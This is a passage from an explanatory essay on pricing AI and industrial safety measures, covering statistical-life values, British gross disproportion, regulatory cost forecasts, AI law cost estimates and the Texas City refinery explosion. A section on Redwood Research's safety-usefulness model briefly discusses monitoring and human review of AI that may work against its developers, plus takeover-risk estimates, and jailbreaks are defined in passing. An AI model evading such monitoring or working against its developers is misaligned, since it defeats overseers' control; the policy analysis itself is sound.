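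Companies may be reluctant to publish sufficiently detailed descriptions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about the same access to its systems and data as its internal risk teams have, partly so that they can monitor figures such as the safety share. But much of what evaluators see may stay private, as a related case shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

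The same concern would apply to a list of research projects. Chan and colleagues propose that governments confidentially collect figures on the distribution of computing power and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets and give officials usable data, but the totals would not show the public which companies devote the least to safety.

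## Cost per unit of risk removed

A safety budget of $40 million a quarter could be far too much or far too little, depending on how much harm it prevents. Industries with a longer history of accidents handle this by dividing the cost by the harm:

*cost per unit of risk removed = cost of the safety measure ÷ harm it is expected to prevent*

Harm can be measured in deaths, doses of radiation or dollars. A motorway barrier that costs $30 million and should prevent six deaths costs $5 million per death prevented. A warning system that costs $8 million and should prevent one death is cheaper in total but worse value, because it costs $8 million per death prevented.

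Expected harm is the size of an accident multiplied by its probability. A measure that halves a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people reduces expected deaths by five, although it will most likely prevent none. Precautions against AI catastrophes are usually like this, which makes them hard to defend in a budget meeting.

### Deaths prevented in US transport

To judge whether $5 million is too much to spend on preventing a death, a regulator needs to know what preventing one is worth. The US Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life, which its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) bases on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on a price for any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death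 on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to the yearly figures on the web page for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). A rule that costs $500 million a year and prevents 50 deaths a year costs $10 million per death prevented, which is below the department's value, so it passes a cost-benefit test.

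The value comes from studies of how much extra employers pay people to do dangerous jobs. The department found 15 such studies and averaged nine of them. It excluded two because it considered their results, about $22 million and $36 million, implausibly high. It applies the same value to everyone, whatever their age or income.

The method does not extend to very large risks, a limit that matters for AI. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk would not pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, because hardly anyone has $1 million. The department warns against using a constant value for risks so large that avoiding them would take a substantial part of a person's income.

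### Radiation doses avoided

Low doses of radiation may cause cancers many years later, and doctors usually can't tell these from other cancers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore puts a price on the dose, measured in person-rems. One person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. Its price is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the estimated health risk from that dose.

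| | Value of a statistical life | Health risk per person-rem | Price per person-rem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 policy | $3.0 million | 7.3 in 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 2015 draft revision | $9.0 million | 5.7 in 10,000 | $5,100 |

The 1995 calculation gives $2,190 per person-rem, which the NRC rounded to $2,000. The NRC proposed $5,100 in its draft revision, and NRC (2022) announced the final version, which includes a method for updating the price. With the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and the draft's estimate of health risk, the price would be about $8,100.

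A $1 million shield that prevents 300 person-rem of exposure costs about $3,300 per person-rem. The same shield would have failed a cost-benefit test at the 1995 price per person-rem and passed at the price in the draft.

AI companies can similarly estimate how many jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) a classifier stops and divide the classifier's cost by that number. But nobody has an estimate of the expected harm per jailbreak that is comparable to the nuclear regulator's 5.7 in 10,000. A company can use the cost per jailbreak stopped to help choose between two classifiers, but not to decide whether either is worth having.

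### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The standard definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The court held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that this was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act that most British safety law is now based on.

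The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces that Act, still uses the definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. In Britain an employer must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and so may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

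HSE has no formula for cases in between, but it describes the rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors start from: a cost of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using 2003 values, including about £1.34 million per death, HSE calculates that eliminating this risk over the 25 years the plant will run would be worth £9,283. Because the consequences are so severe, it might be reasonable to spend up to ten times that, or about £93,000.

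The value of preventing a death has risen since then. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. At that value, preventing the 20 deaths alone would be worth about £11,300. At $1.30 to the pound, the British value is about a fifth of the US transport value, so a measure can easily pass a cost-benefit test in the US but fail in Britain.

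The checklist also limits which costs an employer can claim. Production that is only postponed doesn't count as lost. An oil company that stops pumping for a month can claim roughly the interest on the delayed income, since the oil is still in the ground. By the same reasoning, an AI company could claim little for sales that a late release only postpones.

An employer can't use a cost calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. Good practice settles most British cases without any calculation. AI companies have much less established practice to follow, and for new technologies HSE expects employers to compare the risk with the cost directly.

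### A worked example for AI

In a hypothetical example, an AI company is considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. It estimates that the safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.7 percent.

*expected saving = (1% − 0.7%) × $10 billion = $30 million a year*

The safeguard costs 67 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents, so it is worth having. But the company's estimate of the risk might easily be off by a factor of ten.

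| Yearly chance of the accident | Chance with the safeguard | Expected saving a year | Cost ÷ saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | $300 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.7% | $30 million | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | $3 million | 6.7 |

The safeguard costs almost seven times what it saves if the true chance is 0.1 percent, but saves far more than it costs if the chance is 10 percent. At 0.1 percent, a company required to spend up to three times the benefit would have to spend no more than $9 million, so it could still refuse the safeguard.

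A company won't soon learn from experience whether its estimate of the risk is right. With a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident, it has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and with a 0.1 percent yearly chance, it has a 99 percent chance. Ruling out the 1 percent estimate with 95 percent confidence, the usual scientific standard, would take about 300 years without an accident. The cost is also a forecast, but the company will know the actual figure within a year or two.

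HSE's guidance would make it harder to refuse the safeguard on the lower estimate. It warns that the inputs to such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than that is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out. Here the ratio of cost to saving is only 2.2 times the limit of three. If the chance were 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the saving would be $9 million, the ratio would fall to 2.2, and the company would have to adopt the safeguard.

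The spending limit also depends on how large inspectors judge the risk to be. Even on the lowest estimate, the company would have to spend up to $30 million if they treated the accident as a high risk to the public and allowed a factor of ten, but only up to $6 million if they treated it as a low risk and allowed a factor of two. A company therefore has two reasons to argue for a low risk estimate, because it reduces both the benefit and the multiplier.

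### Choosing among safeguards

Companies usually have more possible safeguards than they can adopt. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way to think about this choice. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if the AI may be working against its developers. In the model, a developer will sacrifice a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost.

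These invented safeguards show how it works. The risk reductions add up when the company uses more than one.

| Safeguard | Usefulness lost | Cut in the yearly chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic monitoring | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Human review | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Gradual release | 3% | 0.2 points |

A company willing to lose 4 percent of usefulness could cut the risk by 0.4 points with human review alone. It would do better to combine monitoring with gradual release, which cuts the risk by 0.5 points for the same loss of usefulness. That combination is on the Pareto frontier, meaning the company can't get more safety without losing more usefulness.

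This company could become safer in two ways. Someone could persuade it to give up 5 percent instead of 4, which would cover both monitoring and human review and cut the risk by 0.7 points. Or researchers could reduce the cost of human review from 4 percent to 3, so that both measures would fit the original budget. Redwood calls the first an increase in the safety budget and the second an improvement in safety technology. Anthropic's newer classifiers are an example of the second.

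The author thinks the model clearly applies to a "rushed reasonable developer", one that is worried about AI risk but has to keep moving, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It also applies when the developer cares less about the risk but concedes a fixed amount to people who care more, such as valuable employees who might quit, and lets them choose the measures.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. If a company wants to satisfy badly informed employees, it will choose whatever pleases them most for the least cost. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience, and legislators have to choose in advance measures that someone can verify. In the example, a company under public pressure might choose human review because people find it reassuring, even though monitoring removes three times as much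 risk per point of usefulness. In such cases, the author recommends judging proposals by political feasibility, which depends partly on cost and partly on how easy the proposals are to understand and check.

The author doubts that a legal ceiling on risk will restore efficient choices by leading companies to look for the cheapest way to get below it. The author expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent chance of an AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would do far more than set a ceiling. An official assessment that put a company below a ceiling lower than that would therefore probably be wrong.

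A figure for the cost per unit of risk removed can look rigorous while measuring the wrong risk, and a company that mainly wants its assessor's approval has little reason to correct it.

### Who should give up the computing power

Gan applies the same kind of ratio to a company's computing power, and asks whether additional computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from research on stronger systems. Both choices reduce service to customers, the second because slower research delays better models.

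The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Whether it is better to take computing power from capabilities research or from customers depends on how much of the computing power customers can use when capabilities research is no longer needed, at the end of the period. If customers can use all the computing power this frees, any delay loses a lot of service, and taking computing power from capabilities research reduces risk by about a quarter less per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If customers can use none of the freed computing power, taking computing power from capabilities research reduces risk by about a third more per unit of lost service. The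 two options are equal if customers end up with 63.5 percent of the company's computing power.

The fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, mentioned earlier, requires the company to do most of the extra safety research early. Spreading the research evenly, at the same total cost to customers, lowers the chance only to about 58 percent. Early research protects against all the danger that follows, and it takes less from customers because the models are still weaker and the company has fewer chips.

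The results rest on some strong assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months.
- Half of the original safety learning would happen without any computing power set aside for it.
- The danger ends when the period does.
- Only one company is regulated, and the model doesn't include rivals' reactions.
- Each additional unit of service is worth less to customers than the one before, at a rate that Gan chose rather than measured.

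The dividing line of 63.5 percent depends heavily on that last assumption. Plausible alternatives move it to anywhere from 37 to 240 percent, and if it is above 100 percent, research should give up computing power however much customers can use. Gan calculates that research should also give up computing power if it starts with more than 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards slowing research. But that 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

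The dividing line for who should pay stays at 63.5 percent whether the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75, 25 or 5 percent, because changing that chance affects both options in the same proportion. A tenfold error in the assumed chance can therefore reverse the decision on whether to buy a safeguard without changing the choice between two safeguards.

### How much a country should spend

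*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers spending by society as a whole and starts with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's economic output, mostly by limiting their activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's annual output of about $85,000.

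What society should spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. Jones's main case assumes the following:

- With no spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

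Under these assumptions, the best course is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Giving modest weight to future generations raises the share to 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of output. The best amount was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else stays as in the main case, the best amount falls from 15.8 percent to zero. A tenfold error can therefore change the national decision, as it can the company's.

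The $100,000 calculation applies the value of a statistical life to a risk well outside the range for which US transport officials consider it reliable. Jones's full model partly corrects for this by assuming that each further dollar removes less risk and is a greater sacrifice. It gives 15.8 percent of output, while a simple approximation that ignores both effects gives 40 percent.

The weakest assumption is about how much risk the money would remove. Nobody has tried to spend even 1 percent of a country's output on AI safety, and there may not be enough researchers or good projects to use that much money. Jones makes a good case that very large spending could be justified, but a finance minister should not treat 8 or 16 percent of output as a target.

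### Whether AI risks can be priced

Critics can argue that such calculations don't apply to AI catastrophes. Road deaths have a known frequency, while estimates of AI risk are judgements that differ by factors of ten or more. Wages for dangerous jobs don't show what people would pay to prevent everyone's death. A precise dollar figure may also make weak guesses look more reliable than they are, and many people are angry when they hear that someone has priced lives.

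The usual reply is that every budget implies a price, even if nobody states it. If a company believes that a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points and turns it down, it has acted as if avoiding the accident were worth less than about $6.7 billion ($20 million ÷ 0.003). The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that explicit values make decisions more consistent, leading to more spending on some risks and less on others.

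This reply is right about the choice, but the uncertainty remains. An observer who thinks the safeguard would cut the chance by only 0.03 points would calculate an implied price of $67 billion from the same decision, which is ten times higher. The company may have refused because it doubted the risk, not because it placed a low value on the victims. An implied price therefore means little unless the company also states the risk reduction it expected.

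Comparing two safeguards against the same accident doesn't require an estimate of what the accident would cost. If the same company spends $50 million on another measure that cuts the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, it pays 7.5 times as much per point as the rejected safeguard would have cost. It should have bought the $20 million safeguard first. This holds even if both estimates of risk reduction are wrong by the same factor, but not if the $20 million safeguard doesn't work.

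A company can also report the break-even point, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost. For the $20 million safeguard and the $10 billion accident, this is 0.2 percentage points a year. Directors can then ask their safety staff whether the safeguard would reduce the risk by at least that much, a question that is easier to discuss than an exact estimate.

For risks that could kill very large numbers of people, the British rule that no calculation can justify an intolerable risk is a better model than a price alone. A government could set a maximum acceptable risk and, for risks below it, use the cost per unit of risk removed to choose among safeguards. Someone would still have to estimate whether a company's risk is below the maximum, so this approach would reduce reliance on prices more than reliance on guesses about probability.

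### The Environmental Protection Agency's change in 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently acted on doubts about pricing, but only for the benefits side of its calculations. For years it had put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules would prevent. On January 12, 2026, it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death. The change came with a rule that weakened pollution limits for gas-burning turbines, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

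The US Environmental Protection Agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Newsday quotes it as saying that it will keep estimating emissions but won't put a dollar value on their effects until it is confident enough in its models. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, objects that this leaves only the costs to industry in the analysis.

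The EPA's concern about precision is reasonable, because estimates of health benefits depend on disputed assumptions. But a reader who sees a cost in dollars and a benefit in tons of soot can't subtract one from the other, and may treat the benefit as zero. Without a dollar value for preventing deaths, a rule that costs $100 million and prevents 20 deaths appears only as a $100 million expense. The US transport value would put the rule's benefit at $284 million and its net gain at $184 million.

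A range would have avoided the false precision without hiding the benefit. The nuclear regulator used low and high values of a statistical life in its draft for this reason, and US transport officials also require both. An AI company that reports the cost of its classifiers in dollars and their benefit as "reduced misuse" makes the EPA's mistake. In the worked example, it could report a cost of $20 million and an expected saving of $3 million to $300 million. That range is too wide to settle the decision, but it shows directors that the decision depends on the risk estimate.

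The missing benefits can be very large. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell (Resources for the Future, November 2026), estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion in losses from air pollution to the climate benefits already forgone.

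## Predicted safety costs and what was later paid

Judging whether a safety rule is worth having also requires knowing its cost. Until the rule takes effect, that cost is a forecast, and much of the data behind it usually comes from the companies that would have to pay. Environmental and workplace rules have existed long enough to compare such forecasts with the actual costs.

### Forecasts and outcomes for 25 rules

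In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared regulators' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later studies of the actual costs. They used only regulators' forecasts because they expected industry to exaggerate. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within its stated range or within 25 percent of it, and judged the size of the reduction in pollution or exposure separately from its cost.

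| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract lists six forecasts of total cost as too low, but in the table six is the number of unit cost forecasts that were too low. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules and lists the total cost forecasts as too high for 14 and too low for three.

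Regulators overestimated total costs much more often than they underestimated them, but sometimes costs were lower because companies did less than the regulator had assumed. In 1976 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, limited emissions from coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking. The industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply, even though each unit of reduction cost more than expected. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead, companies mostly handed out protective gear instead of cleaning the air, which was cheaper but left lead levels in the plants very high. In four of the 12 overestimates of total cost, compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had assumed.

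Forecasts of unit cost for rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency were too high six times and too low six times, so they show no consistent bias. The other six overestimates were for state and foreign rules.

Some rules cost much less than predicted. The direct cost of limiting exposure to vinyl chloride, used to make PVC, was 20 to 25 percent of the forecast, partly because a new production process came onto the market within a year. Regulators also expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows.

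Regulators rarely allow for the possibility that companies will find cheaper ways to comply. The law often requires them to show that an existing technology can meet the standard, so they estimate the cost of using that technology. Companies also complain when an estimate is too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. Officials sometimes soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost.

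Harrington and colleagues worried that their sample might exaggerate regulators' tendency to overestimate costs. Eight of the 25 rules relied on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road tolls, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven of them. Such rules are rare, but economists like to study them, so the sample may include too many. The study also covers only direct costs, so it leaves out managers' time and abandoned innovations.

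The costs of public construction projects, by contrast, are usually underestimated. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, is said to have deliberately underestimated costs to get projects approved, then asked for more money once work had begun. An agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, whereas companies facing a new rule usually want to stop it. An AI company may have both incentives, because its safety team has a reason to give the board a low estimate for a new safeguard and its lobbyists have a reason to give legislators a high one.

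Most later surveys have also found more overestimates than underestimates, but some of their averages are misleading because the average ratio of forecast to actual cost can exceed 1 even when forecasters aren't biased. For example, if one forecast is twice the actual cost and another is half of it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong, so a rule that costs less than expected may also have achieved less than expected. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes a later series of reviews by Resources for the Future. Ten of the 22 benefit forecasts in those reviews were at least 25 percent too high, six were relatively accurate and six were too low.

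### Taking cars apart

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates the cost of safety equipment without relying on what manufacturers say. Since the late 1970s, its contractors have taken apart representative samples of vehicles. They weigh each safety component, identify its materials and how it was made, and estimate the labour and tooling involved. NHTSA then multiplies this cost by 1.51, to cover the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup, and uses the result as the amount the component adds to the vehicle's price.

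In *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, Simons (2024) combined these studies of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. In 2019, safety technologies linked to the standards added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average new car, or 9.2 percent of its price and 7.2 percent of its weight. In 1968, they added $352 (in 2019 dollars) and 34 pounds.

By Simons's method, regulation accounts for $1,604 of the $2,428. Simons counts a technology as voluntary to the extent that manufacturers were already installing it before NHTSA proposed a rule. If 30 percent of cars had it by then and all cars have it now, the rule accounts for the other 70 percent. Antilock brakes, the most expensive item, cost about $402 a car, but only $93 of that is due to regulation because so many cars already had them.

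Dismantling cars gives an independent but incomplete cost figure. It misses temporary costs, such as the engineering time for moving dashboard controls. Simons also leaves out changes to the basic frame, because manufacturers alter it for many reasons besides safety. Nobody had taken cars apart to study some recent standards, so for those Simons used NHTSA's own regulatory estimates. Contractors had studied the same technology at two dates in only a few cases, and Simons used five of these to estimate how quickly costs fall with experience. NHTSA has an interest in showing that its rules are cheap, although it publishes the contractors' studies for others to check.

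*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety technologies cost about $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including the fuel used to carry their extra weight. It estimates the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion without any value for lost quality of life and premature death. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented. The cost was therefore about $1.2 million per death prevented, far below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life, even with none of the cost assigned to the 49 million injuries prevented. Some of the benefit came from drivers' growing willingness to wear seat belts, and the costs exclude the campaigns that encouraged them to do so.

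These studies measure what was spent but don't compare it with NHTSA's predictions. Harrington and colleagues mention one such comparison, in which the rule requiring a third brake light cost about twice the forecast. Simons estimates that the light cost about $9 a car in 2019, so even a large percentage error involved little money per car.

### Europe's 17 percent

The best-known cost forecast for an AI law comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, and two consultancies. It estimated that complying with the proposed EU AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. That figure applied only to systems the law would class as high-risk, and only if a company met none of the requirements already.

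Later that year, Mueller estimated a much larger cost for the whole economy in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor identified as part of a pro-industry US think tank. The researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied their 17 percent by all AI investment, although they had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. On that assumption, the law would add at most 1.7 percent to total AI spending, and the €31 billion would fall to about €3.1 billion, before accounting for what companies already did.

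Mueller and Commission staff also disputed a figure of €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. The figure was probably the sum of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (formal procedures for controlling how a company makes its products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including this cost, while Commission staff called it misleading because most companies making AI already had such systems. Either could be right for a particular company, since a medical device maker probably has such a system and a new software firm may not.

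CEPS acknowledged that the true costs could be higher or lower than it estimated. The Commission, which paid for the study, had an interest in a low figure, and Mueller's employer had an interest in a high one. Haataja and Bryson examined both sides' figures in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* and also criticised the Commission's analysis.

The qualifications soon disappeared. The headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* applies the figure to "total AI investment costs" without mentioning high-risk systems. Researchers still use the forecast. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites up to 17 percent of "the total expense of an AI system", and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both the 17 percent and the €400,000 but limits them to the systems the law affects.

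The €31 billion figure is also still in use. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) uses it in the headline and argues for postponing parts of the law. Bonefeld-Dahl heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the article gives the association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, the cost would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

### Estimates for American laws

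California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026, but nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of what it costs companies. The governor vetoed the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, as too burdensome. An estimate for that bill would not be a good substitute, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as narrower, with fewer obligations.

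The nearest figure is for New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate from the bill's text how long a company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart opposed the bill, but these numbers are small for the companies concerned. At about $100 an hour, the first year would cost $107,000 to $281,000, less than 0.3 percent of the $100 million or more needed to train a model the bill covered. These figures include only staff time and leave out other expenses, such as auditors' fees.

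The legislature has since amended the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement will begin in January 2027, with penalties capped at $1 million per violation. Rinehart therefore estimated the cost of a version of the law that will never apply. Harrington and colleagues found the same problem in older forecasts.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) had already tried this method on other rules. For California's requirement that businesses assess risks to privacy, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while two of the three language models' estimates were 400 to 580. Rinehart took such gaps as a sign that officials underestimate costs. But this only compares one forecast with another, and the three models' estimates for a proposed federal reporting rule were 280, 380 and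 1,140 hours.

Rinehart's long-term total for the privacy assessments also seems to be about ten times too high. The official figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years, discounted at 2 percent a year as Rinehart proposes, they add up to roughly $450 million to $700 million, but the article gives $4 billion to $7 billion. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because Rinehart published the inputs.

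### Publishing the forecast and then the result

A company or government that forecasts the cost of a safety measure should publish a best estimate, a range and the assumptions behind them. It should also say who made the forecast, who paid for it, and what they stand to gain from a high or low figure. A year after the measure takes effect, it should publish the actual cost in the same form. Harrington and colleagues recommended giving a best estimate alongside any legally required maximum, and making a new estimate whenever the rule changes.

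The total isn't enough, as this invented example of an AI rule shows.

| | Forecast | One year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems the rule covers | 200 | 200 |
| Systems that comply | 200 | 120 |
| Cost per complying system | €100,000 (range €60,000 to €150,000) | €110,000 |
| Total cost | €20 million (range €12 million to €30 million) | €13.2 million |

Compliance cost 10 percent more per system than expected, but the total was a third lower because 80 systems did not comply. A newspaper report that the rule cost a third less than expected would be true but misleading. The total was also within the forecast range, so the forecast was accurate by the test Harrington and colleagues used. A wide range is likely to contain the actual cost, so the forecaster should also give a best estimate.

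First-year figures should separate setup costs from running costs, because a quality management system costs several times as much to create as to maintain. Otherwise readers may expect the company to pay the first-year amount every year.

Measuring the actual cost independently is harder for AI than for cars. Anyone can buy a car and take it apart, but outsiders can't inspect the computers that run a commercial model. They can run an openly available model with and without a safeguard to estimate roughly how much computing the safeguard needs. For commercial models, an auditor would need access to the company's logs and staff records.

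California could soon ask companies what they spent complying with SB 53, which will have been in force for a full year at the end of December 2026. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The department could collect the companies' answers and publish them with its recommendations.

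### Whether AI changes too fast

Rapid change in AI is a reason to update forecasts of safety costs more often, although critics could object that a comparison after a year is useless because the company has by then replaced both the model and its safeguards. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent in roughly a year, and anyone still budgeting with the old figure would overestimate the overhead more than twentyfold.

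The phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also involved rapid technical change. A 1986 forecast overestimated the cost. Companies then searched intensively for substitutes, and a 1988 forecast was about right. The 1986 forecast may have been reasonable when it was made, since an immediate ban might well have cost nearly that much.

The objection is stronger against attempts to explain the difference. If a safeguard costs half as much after a year, the safeguard may have improved, the new model may be easier to protect, or the company may have accepted more risk. A company can partly separate these explanations by running the old and new safeguards on the same model, with the same tests of how much misuse they stop. It should do this before retiring the old safeguard.

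Rapid change doesn't always make safety cheaper. The US vehicle emissions inspection programme started well behind schedule and still cost more per unit of pollution removed than forecast. Leike expected more capable models to need new alignment techniques, which could raise costs again, so a company shouldn't assume that its safeguards will stay cheap.

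## What executives are told, and what past accidents show was missing

Cutting a safety measure can look like a pure saving. Suppose a manager cuts $20 million a year from maintenance, and the cut raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 4 percent. The expected loss from accidents rises by $30 million a year, $10 million more than the cut saves. The accounts show only the $20 million saved, because accountants don't record an accident that might happen. Even at the higher risk, a manager who leaves after five years has about an 82 percent chance of having saved $100 million without an accident, and the next manager inherits the risk.

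Executives can notice such a risk earlier if they track the state of precautions as well as past harm. Safety engineers call counts of past harm lagging indicators. They call measures of precautions, such as the share of inspections finished on time, leading indicators. Lagging indicators are harder to dispute, but they give almost no warning of a rare disaster because the count stays at zero until it happens. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board report, compares relying on them alone to driving with your eyes on the rear-view mirror. Leading indicators can show that someone did an inspection, but not that it made the plant safer.

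### Texas City: a falling injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injured 180, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion. The operators' level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid had reached 158 feet.

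BP's executives also relied on too narrow a measure of safety. Their main figure was the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 workers. It left out leaks that hurt nobody, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers showed the head of BP's refining business a "best ever" rate.

Other figures were getting worse. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, leaks rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004. The share of safety tasks from audits and investigations that the refinery completed fell from 95 to 79 percent, below its target of 90. Maintenance spending had already fallen 41 percent during the 1990s. BP then ordered a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it restored.

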